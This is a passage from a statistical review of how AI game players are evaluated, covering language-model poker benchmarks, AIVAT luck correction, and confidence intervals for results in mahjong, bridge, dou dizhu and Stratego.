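The margins are again ambiguous, because the paper calls them standard errors in one place and 95% intervals in another. The improvements for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 are significant either way. For Opus 4.7, the improvement is 1.2 standard errors if the margins are standard errors, and 2.3 if they are half-widths of 95% intervals. The ordinary-prompt result for Opus 4.6 comes from the test by Provost and colleagues, so differences in settings may explain part of that model's improvement.

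The last row suggests that the rules account for much of the models' performance. A player that used no language model and always took the first action the rules permitted did as well as GPT-5.5 with an ordinary prompt. In a sample hand, the only action the rules permitted on the flop was a bet of a quarter of the pot, and the model made that bet. GPT-5.5 still improved on the rules, losing 75 mbb/hand less with them than the rules did alone, a gap of at least 2.6 standard errors. The evidence that either Claude model improved on the rules is weaker.

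*PokerSkill* also states that all three agents outperform Slumbot, which lost 194 mbb/hand to GTO Wizard AI. The paper acknowledges that this comparison is indirect. Slumbot also played its match four years earlier, possibly against a weaker version of GTO Wizard AI.

The paper's short description of AIVAT differs from the original method. Its formula is

corrected result = *v* − Σ (E[*v* | *s*, *a*] − E[*v* | *s*])

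where *v* is the raw result, *s* is a situation, *a* is the action taken, and the expected values assume near-equilibrium play. The sum runs over decision points where those values are known. If that included the language model's own decisions, the formula would erase its mistakes. Suppose the model calls a bet when folding would have been 3 BB better, and the near-equilibrium strategy always folds. The formula would add 3 BB to the model's score, as if the call had been bad luck.

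AIVAT avoids this by correcting only for choices with known probabilities, here the cards and GTO Wizard AI's actions. The formula also leaves out the corrections for cards and the averaging over GTO Wizard AI's possible hands. None of this should affect the results, because GTO Wizard's system calculated the scores, and the components it publishes match the original method.

The newest models in any of these tests are GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, which played in April and May 2026, so the results are a poor guide to how well the models of late 2026 play.

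### Language models against each other

When two language models play each other, the scorer knows neither strategy, so AIVAT can correct only for the cards. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) relied on duplicate play and a very large number of hands instead of AIVAT. Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions, run the Game Arena platform to test models at games.

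Ten models played heads-up no-limit hold'em with stacks of 100 big blinds. Every pair played 20,000 hands, 900,000 in all. The hands came in episodes of 100, and the models played each episode twice, with the cards and seats exchanged. Within an episode, a model could read the full history of earlier hands, including the opponent's folded cards, and adapt. Hands in the same episode are therefore not independent, so the researchers calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole episodes.

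| Model | Win rate (BB/100) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | +47 | 40 to 54 |
| o3 | +30 | 22 to 38 |
| Grok 4 | +27 | 15 to 39 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +18 | 12 to 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +13 | 6 to 20 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +6 | 0 to 12 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −10 | −18 to −2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −15 | −19 to −11 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −19 | −27 to −10 |
| GPT-5 mini | −95 | −103 to −87 |

Only three of the nine gaps between adjacent models in this ranking are statistically significant: the ones just below GPT-5.2, just below Gemini 3 Flash and just above GPT-5 mini. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues divide the models into three tiers, but the gap between Grok 4, the lowest model in the top tier, and Opus 4.5, the highest in the middle tier, is only about 1.4 standard errors.

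The intervals are about as wide as those for the better models in the GTO Wizard Benchmark, although each model played 36 times as many hands. They imply a typical standard deviation of around 16 BB per hand, more than the 13 BB that Burch and colleagues measured for raw results in matches between programs with the same stacks. Duplicate play may have helped less than usual because the two versions of an episode diverge as the models react to different histories. The models also played very loosely, and GPT-5.2 voluntarily put money into 96% of pots. If the researchers resampled single episodes instead of mirrored pairs, their intervals would not reflect the full benefit of duplication. The researchers released records of every hand, so others could still correct the results for luck in the cards.

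The two tests also rank models differently. Gemini 3 Pro did significantly better than Grok 4 against GTO Wizard AI, by 30 BB per 100 hands, but Grok 4 did significantly better in Game Arena, by 42. The stacks, prompts and reasoning settings differed, but the opponents probably mattered too, because aggression is much less effective against a near-equilibrium player like GTO Wizard AI. Grok 4 re-raised 57% of the time when an opponent opened the betting, which Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues think worked mainly against weaker models. It won 90% of its matches against GPT-5 mini but had a winning record in only three of its nine pairings.

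Google also staged a three-day knockout among the top eight models. In *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, Kelly (2026) announced the event and its live commentary by Doug Polk, one of Claudico's opponents. The knockout was for the public, and Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues analysed only the full set of pairings.

### Smaller tournaments

Other tournaments have used far fewer hands. tbreak's *openai o3 wins ai poker tournament* reports that nine models played 3,799 hands in PokerBattle, at blinds of $10 and $20. TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament* reports that the winner, o3, made $36,691 in play money, which is 1,835 BB, or 48 BB per 100 hands. If the per-hand standard deviation was 15 BB, the best of nine equally good players would do at least this well about one time in five. If it was 8.5 BB, as in the online games between humans, luck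 would be very unlikely to explain the result.

In *LLM Poker Arena*, Ohanian (2026) ran a private tournament for $234 in which each pair of six models played 1,000 hands. With a standard deviation of 15 BB per hand, the half-width for a single pairing would be 93 BB per 100 hands. GPT-5.2 won 143 BB per 100 hands over its five matches, which is probably too much to be luck, but most smaller margins would be weak evidence of a difference in skill. Vals AI's *Poker Agent* had 17 models share 20,000 hands at tables of ten, and GPT-5.2 came first there too. GPT-5.2's first place in three separate tournaments is better evidence than its win in either of the smaller tournaments alone.

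*Poker Arena* (2026) tested seven models over 50 sessions of 1,000 hands. Treating each session as one observation would account for learning within a session, but some models could also carry memories between sessions, so the sessions may not be independent.

Duplicate dealing is becoming more common in tests of language models. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues knew of no earlier use of it with these models, but Softmax deals each deck twice with the table rotated by half, and *HoldemAgentBench* plays each set of cards from every position. *HoldemAgentBench* also counts a match as a draw if the players' 95% intervals overlap, which is stricter than the usual significance test. With equal standard errors and independent results, the intervals stop overlapping only when the difference between the players reaches 2.8 times its standard error, while the usual threshold is 1.96. In Game Arena,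 for example, the difference between o3 and Opus 4.5 is significant even though their intervals overlap.

Testers can avoid paying for every hand by having the models write poker programs. In *Husky Hold'em Benchmark*, Kumar, Nguyen and colleagues had each model write a program and improve it over five stages, then entered the programs in a six-player tournament. Such programs can play huge numbers of hands cheaply, and a scorer with access to their code may be able to work out their action probabilities and use AIVAT. But the test measures programming as well as poker, and a model may write a good program on one attempt and a bad one on the next. Playing more hands can't average out this luck, so Kumar and colleagues repeated the whole process several times.

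## Mahjong, bridge, Stratego and other games

A hand of no-limit poker can be worth from zero to 200 big blinds. Many other games end in a plain win or loss, so no result can be much larger than the rest. This makes it easier to work out how many games a test needs, although the number can still be large.

### Counting wins

Score each game as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. If a player wins with probability *p*, the standard deviation of one game is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), which is never more than 0.5. The standard error of the win rate over *n* games is

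√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

For a 95% interval with a half-width of δ around a win rate near 50%, the sample-size formula becomes

*n* = (1.96 × 0.5/δ)²

Distinguishing a 55% win rate from 50% therefore takes (0.98/0.05)² ≈ 384 games. As in poker, an 80% chance of a significant result requires roughly twice as many games.

| True win rate | Games for a half-width equal to the edge | Games for 80% power |
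|---|---|---|
| 51% | 9,600 | 19,600 |
| 55% | 384 | 784 |
| 60% | 96 | 196 |
| 70% | 24 | 49 |

The usual interval fails when there are few games or one side wins nearly all of them. A player who wins five games out of five has an estimated standard error of zero, and the interval shrinks to a single point at 100%. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, avoids this. If *p̂* is the observed win rate and *z* is 1.96, it runs between

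[*p̂* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For five wins out of five, it runs from 57% to 100%.

*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program that plays an online strategy game with hidden information. The program beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. In the longer match, the Wilson interval for its win rate is 68% to 79%, so it was clearly the better player. In the shorter match, the interval is 50.1% to 76% and an exact two-tailed test gives p = 0.065, so that win is only borderline evidence that the program was better.

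### Mahjong: long records on Tenhou

In mahjong, four players hold private tiles and take turns drawing a tile from a face-down wall and discarding one. Players can also claim a tile that another player has just discarded. The first to complete a winning combination wins the round. Luck therefore affects a player's starting tiles, their draws, and what the other three players discard. One opponent's careless discard can let another win the round before anyone else can respond.

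Suphx, a program from Microsoft Research Asia, played Japanese mahjong against people on Tenhou, a site with more than 350,000 active users. A Tenhou game usually lasts 8 to 12 rounds, and a player's ranking points depend on their final place among the four. Li, Koyamada and colleagues (2020), in *Suphx*, report 5,760 games and measure the results by "stable rank", which Tenhou expresses in dan, the levels used in Japanese martial arts:

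stable rank = (5*n*₁ + 2*n*₂)/*n*₄ − 2

Here *n*₁, *n*₂ and *n*₄ are the numbers of first, second and fourth places. The formula gives the level at which a player's ranking points would stay the same on average, if a first place earns 5 units, a second earns 2, a third earns nothing, and a fourth loses *d* + 2 units for a player at *d* dan. A player who finishes equally often in every place has a stable rank of 5.

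The intervals below are calculated from the published shares of first, second and fourth places, assuming that games are independent. Bakuuchi and NAGA were the best earlier programs.

| Player | Games | First places | Fourth places | Stable rank | 95% half-width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suphx | 5,760 | 29.3% | 18.7% | 8.74 | 0.76 |
| Top humans, combined | 8,031 | 28.0% | 20.5% | 7.46 | 0.55 |
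| NAGA | 9,649 | 25.6% | 21.1% | 6.64 | 0.46 |
| Bakuuchi | 30,516 | 28.0% | 22.4% | 6.59 | 0.25 |

Suphx's lead over the top humans is 2.7 standard errors, so it is probably real. The difference in placings is small, though. Suphx came first 1.3 percentage points more often than the humans and last 1.8 points less often. Li, Koyamada and colleagues write that a reliable stable rank takes at least a few thousand games. That agrees with a calculation from Suphx's placings, in which a half-width of 1 dan takes about 3,300 games and a half-width of 0.5 dan about 13,000.

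The figure for human players combines several players who had each reached 10 dan, because none had played enough games in the same room as Suphx to be judged individually. They played most of their games in a higher room that doesn't admit programs. The comparison therefore doesn't show how Suphx would have done against a table of such players.

Suphx also reached 10 dan, but this is weaker evidence than its stable rank. A player's record is the highest level they have ever held, so a lucky streak can raise it. More than 100 people had also reached 10 dan. According to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), NAGA and Tencent's LuckyJ have since reached it too.

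The researchers had much more control when they compared versions of Suphx with each other. They generated one million games in advance, and each version played all of them against three copies of a weaker program. To show the uncertainty in the results, they drew 800,000 of those games at random, repeated this 1,000 times, and plotted the spread. If they drew each game at most once per sample, the samples would overlap so much that this spread would be only half the true standard error. With a million games the error is tiny either way, but the same plot would be misleading for a short match.

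### Mahjong: 24 games from one wall

*Mahjong AI Competition*, by Lu and Li, describes a contest format in which four programs play the same tiles in all 24 seating orders, and the 24 games count as one "duplicate game". The final had 128 rounds in the first competition and 512 in 2022 and 2023, because the best programs were getting closer in strength. Botzone's *The 6th International Mahjong AI Competition* lists 512 rounds again for 2026, which makes 12,288 games from 512 independent deals, and announces a separate track for language models. Lu and Li acknowledge that the format takes too many games for teams to test every version of a program this way during training.

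Seating affects results in mahjong. In *Adapting Rules of Official International Mahjong for Online Players*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) had a champion program play 557,056 games against itself. The first seat won 26.2% of them and the last seat 22.5%. On average, the first seat scored 2.1 points per game more than the last. This exceeds the 1.5-point gap they measured between the best and worst of four leading programs over 1,024 deals with all 24 seatings.

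Wang and colleagues then kept the four programs in fixed seats and dealt new tiles for every game. The programs ranked third and fourth swapped places. Subtracting each seat's average advantage restored the original order, which they take as evidence that their correction works.

However, the two programs that swapped places were only 0.135 points per game apart before the correction. The winner of a game gains at least 32 points and every other player loses at least 8, so the gap between two players in one game has a standard deviation of at least 28 points. Separating the two programs would take more than 160,000 games, and luck could easily have caused the swap. The best program also scored 1.5 points per game more in its fixed seat than in the duplicate format, even after the correction, which adjusts for the seat but not for lucky tiles.

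Replaying a mahjong deal is harder than replaying a poker deal, because a claimed discard changes who draws which tile for the rest of the round. Tang, Chen and Wu measured this effect in Taiwanese mahjong in *An Efficient Method for Assessing the Strength of Mahjong Programs*. With an ordinary wall, 77% to 79% of the tiles drawn differed from those the same seat would have drawn without any claims. When they gave each seat its own section of the wall, the share fell to about 5%.

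They tested both types of wall with a program playing against weakened copies of itself, using each wall twice with the seats rotated. Over matches of 1,000 games, the average error in the win rate was 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points with the ordinary wall and 0.7 to 0.9 with the wall divided into separate sections. Unrelated games would give an average error of 1.1 to 1.3 points, so replaying an ordinary wall seems not to have reduced the error.

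Separate sections cut the variance by a factor of 2 to 3 in these matches, but by a factor of only 1 to 2 in matches of 500 games. These estimates are rough because each comes from 20 to 40 matches.

Under the rules of the Mahjong International League, human players use tiles with serial numbers on their backs, and staff rebuild the same wall after each hand for the next group of players.

### Bridge: Nook against eight champions

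Bridge players have long used duplicate deals, and the best-known recent test of a bridge program followed the same principle. In March 2022, the French company NukkAI matched its program Nook against eight world champions in Paris. Imperial College London's *AI based on Imperial research beats world champion bridge players* reports that the champions played 800 deals, in 80 sets of ten. Each champion played two hands, their own and that of a "dummy" partner, against a pair of robots. Nook played the same cards in the same role against the same robots, and whichever of the two, champion or Nook, scored better over the ten deals won the set.

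Nook won 67 of the 80 sets, according to ZME Science (2022). The 95% interval for its chance of winning a set is 74% to 90%, so luck is not a plausible explanation.

Counting only sets won discarded some of the evidence. If the differences in score are roughly normally distributed and the players are close in strength, recording only who won each set gives about 64% as much information as recording the margin. A match scored by sets therefore has to be more than 50% longer to reach the same precision.

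The match's weakness is that it left out much of the game. In full bridge, the players first bid for the right to name the trump suit and commit themselves to a number of tricks. Here the organisers set the contract in advance, so the players only played the cards. Fortune (2022) quotes posts by Noam Brown, who helped build Libratus and Pluribus, calling bidding the hardest part. He also objected that Nook never played with people, who adapt, unlike a fixed robot.

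The robots were also weaker than human experts, as ZME Science notes. Nook and the champions never played each other, so the result shows whether Nook or the champions scored better against these two robots. This is good evidence about playing out a hand against predictable defenders but much weaker evidence about bridge between experts, and more deals would not have made it stronger evidence about expert play.

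### Dou dizhu: exchanging the roles

In the Chinese card game dou dizhu, one player, the landlord, tries to get rid of all their cards before either of two cooperating peasants does. The landlord starts with more cards but plays alone, so a fair test has to cover both roles.

In *DouZero*, Zha, Xie and colleagues (2021) had each pair of programs play every deal twice, so that each program played once as the landlord and once as both peasants. Over 10,000 deals, DouZero won 58.6% of its games against DeltaDou, the strongest earlier program. Even if the 20,000 games were independent, the standard error would be only about 0.35 percentage points. To compare the best three programs more closely, Zha and colleagues used 100,000 deals and repeated the test five times with new cards.

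The full game of DouDizhu has a bidding phase that decides who becomes the landlord. In a test that included bidding, three different programs played each of 100,000 deals six times, once for every seating arrangement. DouZero again won 58% of its games.

They also scored the games by points, which rewards different play from counting wins. Certain combinations, called bombs, double the points at stake. A program trained to win as many games as possible plays bombs freely, because it loses nothing extra if it is beaten, while one trained on points is more careful. Scoring by points also brings back some of poker's problem with rare large results, which counting wins avoids.

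Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) used the same exchange of roles in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* to test Ataraxos, their family of programs that play several games. Over 10,000 duplicated deals, Ataraxos beat PerfectDou, which had succeeded DouZero as the best program, by 0.199 points with a standard error of 0.015. That implies a standard deviation of 1.5 points per duplicated deal, so about 450 deals would have given an 80% chance of detecting the edge, and programs can easily play that many in this game.

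### Stratego: no cards, but plenty of luck

Stratego has no cards or dice. Two players secretly arrange 40 pieces each on a board and then take turns moving them. A piece's type stays hidden until it meets an enemy piece, and a player wins by capturing the other's flag. Strong players vary their arrangements and moves at random so that opponents can't predict them. A good attack can therefore run into a bomb by chance, and a competent player can sometimes beat a champion.

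DeepMind's program DeepNash played 50 ranked games on the website Gravon in April 2022. It won 42 of them and rose to third place in the site's rankings, according to *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022). Three years later, the Stratego version of Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and then 40 games against visitors to the 2025 world championship.

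The table counts a draw as half a win and calculates intervals with the Wilson formula, so the intervals are slightly too wide where there were draws. Barrage is a shorter version of Stratego with eight pieces per player.

| Program | Opponents | Result | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepNash | Gravon players, 2022 | 42 wins in 50 games | 84% | 71% to 92% |
| DeepNash | players at the 2023 world championship | 19 wins, 9 losses | 68% | 49% to 82% |
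| Ataraxos | Niemeijer | 15 wins, 1 loss, 4 draws | 85% | 64% to 95% |
| Ataraxos | visitors to the 2025 world championship | 38 wins, 2 losses | 95% | 83% to 99% |
| Ataraxos without search, Barrage | Axel Hangg | 29 wins, 17 losses, 4 draws | 62% | 48% to 74% |
| Ataraxos without search, Barrage | Sébastien Crot | 36 wins, 12 losses, 2 draws | 74% | 60% to 84% |
| Ataraxos without search, Barrage | Niemeijer | 26 wins, 21 losses, 3 draws | 55% | 41% to 68% |
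| Ataraxos with search, Barrage | Niemeijer | 31 wins, 14 losses, 5 draws | 67% | 53% to 78% |

DeepNash and Ataraxos have almost the same win rate in their best-known tests, but they faced very different opponents. Sokota and colleagues point out that most strong players had left Gravon by 2022, and that its final ranking for that year lists only 25 people. DeepNash's opponents also didn't know they were playing a program, so they had no reason to search for its weaknesses. At the 2023 championship, DeepNash lost to most of the highest-ranked players it met, including Niemeijer.

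These criticisms come from the builders of a rival program, but they are specific and fit the results. The two programs will probably never play each other, because DeepMind told Sokota and colleagues that DeepNash's code no longer works.

DeepNash's third-place ranking is also imprecise. If Gravon's ratings use roughly the same scale as Elo ratings in chess, the standard error after 50 games at this win rate is about 67 points. DeepNash was 32 points behind second place and 69 behind first.

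Ataraxos beat Niemeijer by so much that 20 games were enough for a statistically significant result. Sokota and colleagues ignored the four draws and calculated the probability that an equal player would win at least 15 of the other 16 games, which is 17 in 65,536 (p = 0.00026). The test is one-tailed, but doubling the p-value for a two-tailed test makes no practical difference.

A smaller edge would probably have gone unnoticed. In 20 games without draws, a player needs at least 15 wins for a significant result in a two-tailed test. A player with a true win rate of 60% would win 15 or more only 13% of the time, compared with 93% of the time for a player with a true win rate of 85%.

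Sokota and colleagues warn that the games were not independent. Niemeijer had three weeks to study a program he knew would not adapt to him, and earned $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. These conditions probably made the test harder for Ataraxos, so the result is still convincing. But 20 games are far too few to show whether he was beginning to find weaknesses by the end.

In Barrage, Ataraxos finished ahead in all four series, and the combined evidence from the 200 games is very strong. But only the series against Crot and the second series against Niemeijer are statistically significant on their own.

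Sokota and colleagues also write that their program did substantially better against Niemeijer when it used search, simulating possible continuations before each move, than when it did not. The improvement from 55% to 67% is only 1.3 standard errors. They chose Niemeijer for the second series because he had lost by the smallest margin in the first round of matches, and a program's lowest result will usually be followed by a better one even if the program has not improved. But he had also had 50 games to learn the program's habits. Their tests between programs are better evidence that search helps.

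### Which corrections work outside poker

Duplicate play needs a deal that the organiser can control and repeat, as in mahjong, bridge and dou dizhu. Stratego has no deal. An organiser could fix both players' starting arrangements and have them swap sides, but choosing an arrangement is part of the skill that the match should measure.

Even where a deal can be repeated, the gain depends on how much of the luck it contains. Suppose that two equally good players play a game twice with the same random start and exchange seats. If the start gives the first seat a winning chance of *p*, the variance of their average result, compared with two unrelated games, is

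4 × average of *p*(1 − *p*)

If the start has little effect on who wins, so that *p* is always 40% or 60%, the replay saves only 4% of the games, compared with 64% if *p* is always 10% or 90%. *Seeding for Success* (2025) tried such replays in a range of tabletop games and found that they usually narrowed the interval for the win rate by only about 0.1% to 0.4%. Exchanging seats is still worthwhile, because it removes any advantage of moving first.

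AIVAT needs a full record of the game, one player's action probabilities and a usable value function, but it doesn't need a repeated deal. In 2026 it is still used mainly in poker, as in Li and colleagues' work on AV-AIVAT. The 2025 and 2026 tests in mahjong and dou dizhu described above used replayed deals instead, and Sokota and colleagues published uncorrected results for Stratego.

Stratego still looks like a reasonable candidate for variance reduction. Ataraxos picks its arrangements and moves at random, using probabilities that its developers can record, and it already estimates the chance of winning after each move it considers. A scorer could use those estimates to correct for the program's random choices, much as Burch and colleagues did for DeepStack's freezeouts.

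Variance reduction would probably help less in Stratego than in poker. Stratego has no cards to correct for, and the human's choices would stay uncorrected. Scorers also couldn't average over every arrangement the program might have had, as they do with hands in hold'em, because there are more than 10³³ of them.

Mahjong would suit a correction for luck in the tiles alone, like MIVAT's for luck in the cards. Suphx's developers had already trained a model to predict a player's final result from the rounds played so far, but its predictions don't take account of the tiles in a player's hand, so it could not be used to measure the value of a lucky draw. Li, Koyamada and colleagues proposed taking the players' starting hands into account, but to improve Suphx's training rather than to score its games.
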